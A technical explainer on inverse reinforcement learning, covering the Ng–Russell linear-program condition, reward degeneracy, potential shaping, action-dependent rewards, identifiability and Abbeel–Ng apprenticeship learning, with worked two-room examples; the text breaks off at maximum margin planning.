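# Inverse reinforcement learning with action-dependent rewards and partial observability

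## The inverse problem and the formulation of 2000

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In IRL, a learner (a person or a program) observes an expert and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is the best available.

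The computer scientist Stuart Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, roughly as Choi and Kim (2011) restate it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. Given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body, the learner must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Control engineers had an older version of the question. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman sought all the quadratic costs under which a given linear control law is optimal, and gave a complete answer for systems with a single control variable. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the inverse reinforcement learning problem an exact form that a computer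 could solve.

The problem had both scientific and engineering motives. Slides on the paper, Sambuz's *1. Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning 2. Apprenticeship*, give the example of a foraging bee, which trades off nectar against flight time and the risk from wind and predators. A biologist can watch the flights but has to infer how the bee weighs these factors. In engineering, Choi and Kim describe spoken dialogue systems, whose reward has to balance successful conversations against penalties for failed ones and for asking the user more questions. Engineers usually adjust these numbers by hand until the system behaves well. A reward inferred from a competent operator's behaviour would replace the hand-tuning and carry over to similar tasks more easily than a copy of that behaviour.

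### Markov decision processes

Ng and Russell stated the problem for a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has states s, actions a, probabilities T(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the 2000 formulation, the reward R(s) depends only on the state.

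A policy π assigns an action to every state. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward from following π from state s onwards:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,π(s)) V(s')

where the sum runs over next states s'. The Q function is the expected discounted reward from taking some action a first, whether or not π recommends it, and following π afterwards:

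Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it chooses has the highest Q-value. If no single departure from the policy raises the total reward, no series of departures does either.

The inverse problem is to find every reward function R for which the expert's policy is optimal, given the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, γ and the policy itself.

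### The condition on a state-only reward

The derivation takes a few lines of matrix algebra. Write the rewards as a vector R with one entry per state, and the values as a vector V. Let Tπ be the matrix whose row for state s holds the transition probabilities under the expert's action there, and let Ta be the corresponding matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The equation for V becomes V = R + γTπV, and solving it gives

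V = (I − γTπ)⁻¹R

with I the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ is below 1. Its entries are discounted counts of future visits: the entry in row s and column s' is the number of times the expert, starting from s, can expect to be in s', with later visits counting for less.

Optimality requires the Q of the expert's action to be at least the Q of any other action a. Both sides of that comparison contain R(s), because the agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does next. The term cancels, as the lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make explicit, and what remains is TπV ≥ TaV. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

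(Tπ − Ta)(I − γTπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The inequality applies to each entry of the vector separately. It requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high after the expert's action as after any other. The condition is necessary and sufficient, so it describes exactly the rewards that fit the policy. It is also linear in R, because the matrix that multiplies R is fixed once the learner knows the environment and the policy. The immediate rewards cancel only because R does not depend on the action. They remain in the inequality that Choi and Kim prove for R(s,a).

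### The two-room example

For example, an environment might have two rooms, A and B. In either room the expert can choose "stay" or "move", both actions always succeed, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The learner observes that the expert moves from A to B and then stays there.

An expert in B stays there and collects R(B) at every step, so V(B) = R(B)/(1 − 0.9) = 10R(B). An expert in A collects R(A) once and then moves to B, so V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). The matrices give the same result. Both rows of Tπ are (0, 1) because the expert's next room is always B, and (I − γTπ)⁻¹ has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10).

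In room A the alternative to moving is to stay, so the condition requires V(B) ≥ V(A). In room B the alternative is to move back to A, and the requirement is again V(B) ≥ V(A). The difference V(B) − V(A) equals R(B) − R(A), so the whole condition comes down to

R(B) ≥ R(A)

A reward of 0 in A and 1 in B satisfies this. So does −40 in A and 3 in B, and so does 0 in both.

### Degeneracy and potential shaping

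In every MDP, the all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, and so does any reward that is the same in all states. A learner that recovers such a reward has explained the expert's behaviour without finding out anything about the expert. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the word "degeneracy" for the more general problem that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards.

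Some of this freedom is harmless. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, changes the units or the zero point but not the ranking of policies. In the two-room example, no other freedom remains once the learner requires R(B) to be strictly larger. Adding a third room introduces a harmful kind. Suppose the expert can get from any room to any other in one step, and goes to B from both A and C. The condition then requires R(B) to be at least R(A) and at least R(C), but it doesn't determine the order of R(A) and R(C). If someone later locks room B, the learner cannot tell which of the other two rooms the expert would prefer.

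Rewards that may depend on the next state bring in a further ambiguity, which the lecture notes *Inverse RL* trace to work by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, a "potential", and add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s'. This is potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The reason is a cancellation over time. Each step adds a discounted Φ for the state the agent enters, and the following step subtracts the same amount again. Over an endless run only −Φ of the starting state survives. Every policy's value from s therefore falls by Φ(s), the same amount for all of them, and the best policy stays the best.

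In the two rooms, start from a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, and set Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10:

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 1 | −10 | −9 |

With the new reward, an agent gets nothing for staying in B, gains 9 for arriving there and loses 9 for leaving. Moving to B and staying is still optimal, and a single wrong step reduces discounted reward by 0.9 under either version. The two rewards imply quite different things about what the expert cares about, even though they lead to the same behavior. Restricting the reward to R(s) keeps this ambiguity out of the example, because the new reward depends on the room alone only if Φ is constant, and a constant Φ just adds a constant to the reward.

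### Choosing one reward by linear programming

The condition gives a set of rewards, and Ng and Russell wanted a single one. They proposed two preferences. A good reward should make the expert's action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and it should be simple, which they took to mean zero in most states. Together with the condition these make an optimisation problem:

maximise Σₛ minₐ [(Tπ(s) − Ta(s))(I − γTπ)⁻¹R] − κ‖R‖₁

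subject to (Tπ − Ta)(I − γTπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every a, and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax for every s

Here Tπ(s) and Ta(s) are the rows for state s, and the minimum runs over the actions that the expert does not take there. The first term is the margin, summed over states. The second penalizes the sum of the absolute rewards, with weight κ. The bound Rmax is needed because doubling a reward doubles its margin, so without a bound the maximum could be infinite.

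The margin and the penalty are both piecewise linear, so the problem converts into a linear program, which standard software reliably solves to the global optimum. The conversion adds one variable per state to represent the smallest gap. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write out the program for a modern solver and count 2mk inequalities for m states and k actions. They contrast it with most later IRL methods, which search for a local optimum and may return different answers on different runs. This inconsistency is a drawback for a psychologist who plans to base further experiments on an inferred reward.

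The two rooms show how much the preferences contribute to the answer. The margin is R(B) − R(A) in each room, so with Rmax = 1 the learner maximises

2(R(B) − R(A)) − κ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

For any κ below 2, the solution is R(A) = −1 and R(B) = 1. If the learner also rules out negative rewards, the solution is R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1. Whether room A is unpleasant or neutral therefore depends on a bound the learner chose, not on the expert's behaviour. For κ above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin, and the solution is the degenerate reward, which is zero in both rooms.

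Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. Above a certain weight, which the learner can compute from the margin term, the all-zero reward is optimal. They suggest searching for a κ just below this threshold to get the simplest reward that still explains some of the behavior. Choi and Kim instead criticized the use of the minimum in the margin. When two actions are equally good, the smallest gap is zero however bad the remaining actions are. They had more success summing the gaps over all the alternatives.

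None of this helps if the expert is not optimal for any single reward. An animal that pursues one goal and then another may take different actions in the same place, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the program is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They therefore divide the record into stretches with one goal each and, for each stretch, impose the inequalities only on the states the expert visited.

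### The other two algorithms

The linear program needs one unknown per state, so it cannot handle a continuous state such as a position and a speed. Ng and Russell's second algorithm, which still assumes a fully known policy, writes the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s), and solves for the weights. Values are also linear in the weights, so the problem remains a linear program. The algorithm checks the inequalities only on a finite sample of states. Because a weighted sum of the features may not make the expert exactly optimal, the program allows violations but counts them double, a factor that Choi and Kim describe as a heuristic choice.

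The third algorithm covers the common case in which the learner has only recordings of the expert's trajectories. It starts from a random policy and estimates the expert's value from the recordings. It then chooses the reward weights that favour the expert most strongly over the policies found so far, computes the optimal policy for the resulting reward, adds that policy to the list and repeats. The learner still has to know the transition probabilities. Feature-matching methods later developed from this algorithm.

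### Experiments

The tests in the 2000 paper were small. According to Sambuz, the first has an agent cross a 5×5 grid from the bottom-left corner to the top-right one, the only square with a reward of 1, and 30 per cent of the agent's moves go in a random direction. *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject in The Gradient, reproduces the paper's plots for the grid and notes that the estimated reward becomes simpler as the penalty weight rises. A second test used the "mountain car", a standard problem in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. The reward in this test was built from 26 bell-shaped functions.

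The test of the trajectory algorithm used a continuous version of the grid, a unit square with a reward of 1 in one corner region. Each step covered 0.2 with some noise added, and the algorithm had 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps for each policy. The optimal policy for the fitted reward differed from the true optimal policy in 3 to 10 per cent of cases, but the two policies did not differ significantly in quality under the true reward. This is a good result for imitating the expert in the same square. It is weaker evidence that the fitted reward is correct, since any non-degenerate reward in the feasible set could do equally well there.

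Zhu and colleagues compared the recovered reward directly with the true one, on a 16×16 grid with five actions and a 10 per cent chance of a random move. The linear program took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity of the two rewards was 0.85 (proportional rewards score 1 and unrelated ones about 0), and the optimal action was the same under both in 94 per cent of states. The constraints force the expert's policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, so in the remaining states that reward presumably makes two actions tie.

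### Two assumptions

In all these tests the true reward depended only on the state. Many real preferences also depend on the action, because actions differ in effort, fuel use and risk. Suppose the expert in the two rooms prefers B but finds moving so tiring that it stays in whichever room it is in. Under the state-only condition, staying in A implies R(A) ≥ R(B), and staying in B implies R(B) ≥ R(A). The two rewards must then be equal, so the learner must wrongly conclude that the expert is indifferent between the rooms.

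The formulation also assumes that the expert observes the full state. Russell's 1998 list included the agent's sensory inputs, but these have no separate role in an MDP because the agent observes the state directly. Choi and Kim object that an expert may well be acting optimally with limited senses, and a learner who ignores those limits will mistake a sensible response to uncertainty for an unusual preference. According to a summary by Mittal (2023), Ng and Russell left partially observable environments as an open question, along with potential shaping and the identifiability of the reward.

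## Rewards that depend on actions and next states

An action can have a drawback that does not show in the states before and after it. A courier burns fuel on every trip, a drug has side effects that grow with the dose, and a spoken dialogue system makes its user less patient with every question. A state-only reward R(s) can account for such drawbacks only if the state records them. A state-action reward R(s,a) can penalize the action directly, and a transition reward R(s,a,s') can also depend on the next state.

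Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, model a shop whose profit depends on the state, the action and the next state. The shop has room for two units of a product. The storage cost, 1 per period for each unit in stock, depends on the state. The cost of placing an order, 4 plus 2 per unit, depends on the action. Revenue is 8 per sale and depends on the next state, because the number of sales can only be determined from the stock that remains.

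### The condition for optimality

With a reward R(s,a), the derivation from the state-only case needs one change. Let Rπ be the vector whose entry for state s is R(s,π(s)), the reward for the expert's action there, and let Ra be the vector with entries R(s,a) for some fixed action a. The value of the expert's policy satisfies V = Rπ + γTπV, so

V = (I − γTπ)⁻¹Rπ

As before, no single departure from the policy may do better:

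Rπ + γTπV ≥ Ra + γTaV for every action a

Substituting for V and collecting terms gives the condition that Choi and Kim prove:

Rπ − Ra + γ(Tπ − Ta)(I − γTπ)⁻¹Rπ ≥ 0 for every action a

The difference Rπ − Ra is what the expert gains or loses immediately by its choice, and the remaining term is what it gains or loses later. An optimal expert can accept a loss in one term if a gain in the other makes up for it. If the reward depends only on the state, Rπ and Ra are equal, and dividing by γ leaves the condition from 2000.

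The optimality condition is still linear in the reward, so linear programming still works, but with |S||A| unknowns, one for each state-action pair, instead of |S|. In Choi and Kim's version, which uses their sum of margins, the sparsity penalty and the bound Rmax now apply to every R(s,a). The number of optimality inequalities stays the same. On a 5×5 grid with four actions, there are still 75 inequalities, but 100 unknown rewards instead of 25.

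The extra unknowns are also poorly constrained. V depends only on the rewards for actions the expert takes. The reward for an action the expert never takes in a given state appears in a single inequality, which sets an upper limit but no lower limit, so the expert's behaviour doesn't show how unattractive that action was.

Suppose the tired expert, who prefers room B but stays in whichever room it is in, gets a reward of 0 per step in A and 1 in B, with a penalty of c for each move. Staying in A is worth 0. Moving to B and remaining there is worth −c + 0.9 × 10, or 9 − c. The expert stays in A if c is at least 9, so an action-dependent reward can represent a preference that the state-only condition ruled out. Even a learner who knew the reward for being in each room could conclude only that the penalty is at least 9.

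### An expert who always moves

Now suppose the expert moves back and forth between rooms A and B forever. Under a state-only reward, moving out of A is optimal only if V(B) ≥ V(A), and moving out of B is optimal only if V(A) ≥ V(B). So V(A) = V(B), and therefore R(A) = R(B). Staying in either room would then be as good as moving, so the reward doesn't explain why the expert always moves.

A reward of 1 for "move" and 0 for "stay" does explain the expert's behavior. The expert collects 1 at every step, so both rooms have a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An expert who stays once and then resumes moving gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so moving is better by 1 in each room.

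To find all the rewards that fit, note that staying for one step merely delays everything else. Staying in A is no better than moving if R(A,stay) + 0.9V(A) ≤ V(A), or R(A,stay) ≤ 0.1V(A). Solving for the values of the two rooms gives

R(A,stay) ≤ (10/19) R(A,move) + (9/19) R(B,move)

R(B,stay) ≤ (9/19) R(A,move) + (10/19) R(B,move)

The reward for staying must not exceed a weighted average of the rewards for moving, with slightly more weight on the move that comes next. A reward of 1 for leaving A and 0 for everything else also satisfies both inequalities strictly. Under that reward, the expert earns nothing for moving from B to A and goes back only so that it can leave A again.

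Choi and Kim's linear program does select one of these rewards. The sum of the margins is

R(A,move) + R(B,move) − R(A,stay) − R(B,stay)

With Rmax = 1 and κ below 1, the solution is 1 for each move and −1 for each stay. If the learner rules out negative rewards, the solution is 1 for each move and 0 for each stay. The learner's bound again determines whether staying is unpleasant or neutral. Only the preference for wide margins rules out the courier's reward.

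### A reward that fits any policy

The reward for moving worked because it paid the expert for doing what it did. The same device works for any deterministic policy π in any MDP. Define

Rπ(s,a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

Suppose the reward, written as a function of state and action, is 1 when the agent takes the expert's action π(s) and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π collects 1 at every step, so V is 1/(1 − γ) in every state. If it departs from π once, it loses the 1 for that step, but its later rewards don't change because V is the same wherever it lands. The expert's action is therefore worth exactly 1 more than any other action in every state.

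So a learner who allows arbitrary state-action rewards can never conclude that a deterministic expert is irrational or has no goal. An expert who always moves between two rooms, or one whose action in each state was chosen once at random, is strictly optimal for some reward. State-only rewards are slightly more restrictive. The zero reward still makes every policy optimal, but no state-only reward makes the always-moving expert strictly optimal.

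A preference for simple explanations may not exclude the reward defined above. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner who knows neither the reward nor how the expert plans. They show that this reward, combined with a planner that looks only at the immediate reward, reproduces any given policy. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy, and this one is hardly longer than a description of the policy. They conclude that it is among the simplest available, and probably simpler than a reasonable account of a human's goals and biases. The problem here is easier because the learner assumes the expert is optimal, but that assumption doesn't exclude the reward either.

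The reward for copying π is adequate for imitation. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier method, soft Q imitation learning, that deliberately gives a reward of 1 for matching the expert's demonstrations and 0 for all other behaviour. They object that such methods sacrifice the accuracy of the reward, which a learner needs to predict the expert's behaviour in a different environment. The reward for copying π makes π optimal under every set of transition probabilities, so a learner using it would predict that the expert would keep choosing the same actions if the environment changed, for example after someone rearranged all the doors.

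The simplest version of the algorithm in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) learns a reward similar to this one. It learns the "advantage" of each action, which is the action's Q-value minus the value of the state. The advantage is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. For the always-moving expert with a reward of 1 per move, it is 0 for moving and −1 for staying, which is the original reward minus a constant. In several of the paper's experiments, the learned advantage only encouraged an agent to mimic the expert, and it led to poor behaviour when the environment changed.

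### Rewards that depend on the next state

A transition reward R(s,a,s') seems to call for still more unknowns, one for every combination of state, action and next state. In a single fixed environment they are unnecessary. The agent chooses its action before it learns the next state, so only the average reward affects its choice:

R(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s')

Replacing the transition reward with this average leaves every Q-value and every optimal policy unchanged. Ma and Yu point out that this holds for an agent that cares only about the expected total reward. An agent that wants to avoid large losses also cares about the spread of rewards, which the average discards.

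Ma and Yu's shop example shows what the average leaves out. Suppose the shelf is empty and the shopkeeper orders two units at a cost of 8. The column for the original street uses their probabilities, and the column for a busier street uses invented ones for comparison.

| Units sold | Stock left | Reward | Probability, original street | Probability, busier street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −8 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
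| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The average reward is 0 on the original street and 3.2 on the busier one. Someone who had recorded only R(s,a) = 0 would use the wrong value on the new street, even though the shop's prices and costs had not changed.

Learning the full R(s,a,s') from the shopkeeper's behaviour would not solve the problem. Suppose the three rewards in the table are −k, 0 and k. On the original street their average is 0 for every k, so the shopkeeper's orders contain no information about whether k is 8, 800 or −8. On the busier street the average is 0.4k, which could be any number. A learner that chose k = −250 would expect to lose 100 by placing an order that actually earns 3.2.

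Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that this happens generally. They define an "S'-redistribution" as any change to R(s,a,s') that keeps its average the same under the original transitions. For any state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, the learner can redistribute the reward so that its average under the new probabilities equals any chosen number. Fixing the old and new averages gives two linear equations in the rewards for the possible next states. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The learned reward is thus essentially unconstrained wherever the environment has changed, even with unlimited data from the original environment.

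### Turning an action reward into a state reward

A state-only reward can do the work of an action-dependent one if the state includes a record of what the agent has just done. aimacode's *Exercise 17.6*, from the exercises to a standard AI textbook, asks students to convert R(s,a,s') into R(s,a) and then R(s,a) into R(s) without changing which policies are optimal. Ma and Yu's construction, in the simple case of a fixed reward R(s,a), uses augmented states of the form

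(previous state, previous action, current state)

The current state transitions as before, and the other two entries record the previous state and action. The reward of an augmented state is R(previous state, previous action)/γ. Dividing by γ cancels the extra discounting that comes from receiving each reward one step late. A separate set of starting states, with zero reward, covers the first step, when there is no previous action.

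In the two-room example, the augmented states are "stayed in A", "moved from A to B", "stayed in B" and "moved from B to A", plus a starting state for each room. The reward is 1/0.9, about 1.11, in the two states that the agent reaches by moving, and 0 in the rest. An expert who starts in A and always moves receives 0 at the first step and 1.11 at every later step. The discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, as before. A state-only reward can now explain the expert who always moves, because "moved from A to B" and "stayed in B" are separate states.

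*Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)* (2022) gives a more compact version, in which the state stores the latest reward instead of the action that produced it. This suits ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is given, but in IRL the learner doesn't yet know the rewards it would need to store.

Augmentation makes the 2000 condition applicable to action-dependent rewards, but it doesn't make the inference easier. There are still |S||A| rewards to find, now spread over as many as |S|²|A| augmented states. A reward of 1/γ in every augmented state whose recorded action was the expert's choice still fits whatever policy the expert follows. Skalse and colleagues observe that someone designing a task can rely on the equivalence between the forms of reward, because they can add whatever states are convenient, but that it may fail for someone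 interpreting data. For example, a biologist whose tracking device logs only an animal's positions may have no record of the effort the animal put into reaching them.

### State-only or action-dependent?

The simplest argument for keeping rewards state-only is that this leaves fewer unknowns to infer from the same behaviour. In Fu and colleagues' small test problems, which have 16 states and 4 actions, a state-only reward has 16 unknowns and a state-action reward has 64.

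The other argument concerns transfer, the use of a learned reward in an environment with different transitions. Potential shaping can turn a good state-only reward into a state-action reward that works only in the expert's environment. In the two-room example, the shaped reward is 9 for moving out of A, −9 for moving out of B and 0 for staying in either room. If a fault swaps the controls, "move" leaves the agent where it is and "stay" takes it to the other room. The shaped reward for choosing "move" in A is still 9, so the agent can collect 9 at every step without leaving A, and it will go from B to A to do so. With the original reward, 0 in A and 1 in B, the agent would go to B and stay there under either set of controls.

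Fu and colleagues use a general form of this example to argue for state-only rewards. They prove that, under a condition on how states connect, such a reward carries over to any transitions if the expert's true reward is also state-only. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) reports a test consistent with this, in which a learner restricted to state-only rewards closely recovered a true reward equal to the negative of the distance from each position to the goal. Zeng and colleagues recommend state-only rewards for transfer and state-action rewards for imitation.

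All this support rests on the premise that the true reward depends only on the state. Skalse and colleagues note that restricting the form of the reward means making this assumption about the expert, and that it may be unwarranted. If the assumption is false, the restriction produces an error that more data from the same environment cannot correct. The state-only reward inferred from the tired expert would give a robot no reason to prefer B or save effort, so it would misrepresent the expert's wishes in the old environment as well as any new one.

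A compromise is to let actions matter in a limited way, for instance by writing the reward as R(s) + m(a), with the same bonus or cost for an action wherever the agent takes it. This has |S| + |A| unknowns. Setting m(stay) to 0, the inequalities for the expert who always moves become

m(move) ≥ (9/19) |R(A) − R(B)|

so the learner finds that moving is worth at least about half the difference between the rooms. Behaviour can also contradict a reward of this form. If an expert faces two situations that its actions cannot change, and strictly prefers a different action in each, then no single set of bonuses fits.

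The alternative to restricting the reward is to collect more varied evidence. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that reliable transfer to new transitions requires knowing the expert's reward up to a constant. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) try to find transferable rewards by choosing the environments in which to observe the expert.

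## Matching feature counts and maximising margins

A learner can match the expert's performance in the environment where it watched the expert without identifying the reward, as long as its policy does about as well as the expert's under every reward the expert might have. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) developed the trajectory algorithm of 2000 into a method guaranteed to find such a policy. They called this task apprenticeship learning.

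### Feature expectations and the value bound

The learner first chooses k features φ₁(s,a), …, φ_k(s,a), numbers that describe what might matter about taking action a in state s. For a driver, one feature could be 1 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere, and another could be 1 in a collision. As in the second algorithm of 2000, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights α:

R(s,a) = α·φ(s,a)

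Abbeel and Ng work with features of the state, but remark that features of the state and action cause no additional difficulty.

The feature expectation μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature when an agent follows the policy π:

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)]

If a feature is 1 in room A and 0 in room B, its entry in μ is the discounted number of steps spent in A. Since the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy from the starting state is linear in μ:

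V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ α·φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = α·μ(π)

Writing μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, the gap in value between the expert and any other policy is therefore

|V(π_E) − V(π)| = |α·(μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖α‖ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. For any weight vector α of length at most 1, a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's therefore earns a reward within ε of the expert's. This holds even if the expert is not optimal.

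The learner can estimate μ_E by summing the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging the sums. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) gives this estimate for state-action features.

### Finding a policy that matches

Abbeel and Ng keep the loop of the 2000 trajectory algorithm, but limit the length of the weight vector and add a rule for stopping:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
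2. Find the weights α, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward α·φ, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2, the inverse reinforcement learning step, looks for a reward that would explain why the expert did not use any of the listed policies. The limit on the length of α is quadratic, so this step is a quadratic program instead of the linear program from 2000. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here, one group is the expert's μ_E and the other is the listed policies.

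When the algorithm stops, at least one listed policy comes within ε of the expert's value, but which one depends on the unknown weights. A designer can try the policies and pick an acceptable one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of a run and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its components' feature expectations, so a second quadratic program can find the mixture closest to μ_E, which never needs more than k + 1 policies.

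The projection version replaces step 2 with a formula. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses μ_E − μ̄ as the weights. It computes the optimal policy for those weights, then moves μ̄ to the point nearest to μ_E on the line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations.

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds of the order of

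k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

They also prove that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) recorded trajectories suffice for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For four features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this worst-case bound is about 4,060 trajectories. In a test on a 128×128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories. A learner that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more.

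The projection version converged slightly faster in the grid test. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that this version is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method, and found a variant whose error shrinks by a constant factor per round. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) derives a better convergence rate for the quadratic-program version than for the original projection version.

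### Driving in five styles

Abbeel and Ng's main demonstration was a simulated motorway on which the learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than every other car. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features record the car's position across the road and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style. Abbeel and Ng then chose a policy by inspection.

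The table gives some results for the "nice" style, which avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, and the "nasty" style, which hits as many cars as possible. The values are scaled so that the five road positions add up to 1.

| Style | Quantity | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Demonstration | 0.000 | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.598 |
| Nice | Learned policy | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.229 | 0.604 |
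| Nice | Weight | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | Demonstration | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.467 | 0.470 |
| Nasty | Learned policy | 0.133 | 0.105 | 0.320 | 0.576 |
| Nasty | Weight | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |

The learned policies recognisably reproduced all five driving styles. This was judged by eye because there was no true reward to score them against, but the similar feature counts support it. The weights mostly make sense, with collisions bad for the nice driver and good for the nasty one. But the nasty driver's weights also favour the middle and right lanes over the left, even though its only stated aim was to hit cars. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

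"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" lists "not changing lanes too often" in its introduction as something drivers care about, but none of the fifteen features in its driving experiment counts lane changes. A driver who weaves between two lanes can have the same lane counts as one who spends the first half of the trip in one lane and the second half in the other.

### A perfect match with the wrong behaviour

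The two-room example shows how serious such an omission can be. The expert who always moves, starting in A, is in A at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. If the only features are "in A" and "in B", its discounted count for A is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and its count for B is 0.9 times that, about 4.74.

Start the projection version with the policy "always stay", whose counts are 10 and 0. The weights are the differences, −4.74 for A and 4.74 for B. The best policy for that reward is to move to B once and stay there, with counts of 1 and 9. The line between (10, 0) and (1, 9) passes exactly through the expert's point, so the algorithm stops after one round with a mixture of the two policies:

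| Policy | Steps in A | Steps in B | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move (expert) | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 |
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Move once, then stay | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 47:53 mixture of the last two | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.53 |

Under any state-only reward, the mixture earns the same reward as the expert. But if the expert's true reward is instead 1 per move, the expert earns 10 and the mixture earns about 0.53.

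The bound still holds, because it covers only rewards built from the matched features, and a reward for moving is not a weighted sum of "in A" and "in B". Abbeel and Ng also allow for rewards that the features fit imperfectly, but the bound then loosens in proportion to the largest error. The best fit here is a reward of ½ in each room, which is wrong by ½ at every step. Over a discounted total of 10 steps, the error in each policy's value can reach 5, so the gap between two policies can reach 10, close to the actual gap of 9.47.

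Matching feature counts also does not determine which policy to choose, since the expert's policy and the mixture have the same counts. Maximum-entropy methods resolve this by choosing the most random behaviour that matches those counts.

The example works once the features depend on the action as well as the state. With one feature for each of the four state-action pairs, starting again from "always stay" gives weights of −10 for staying in A, 5.26 for leaving A, 0 for staying in B and 4.74 for leaving B. The optimal policy is then to move at every step, which matches the expert exactly. Starting from "move once, then stay" leads to the same policy, but the weights, in the same order, are 0, 4.26, −9 and 4.74. The lowest weight is on staying in A in the first run and on staying in B in the second, entirely because of the arbitrary choice of first policy.

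With one feature per state-action pair, the guarantee covers every possible R(s,a). But μ_E then fixes how often the expert takes each action in each state it visits, so matching it exactly means copying the expert's policy in those states. The number of trajectories needed for the guarantee also grows with the number of features. A short list of features lets the learner generalise from a few trajectories, provided that the list includes everything the expert cares about.

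### Margins that grow with the error

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, had a different goal, which was to find one set of weights that makes a planner imitate a teacher on many maps, including new ones. For a single demonstration, their problem is

minimise ½‖α‖² + Cζ

subject to α·μ_E + ζ ≥ α·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π

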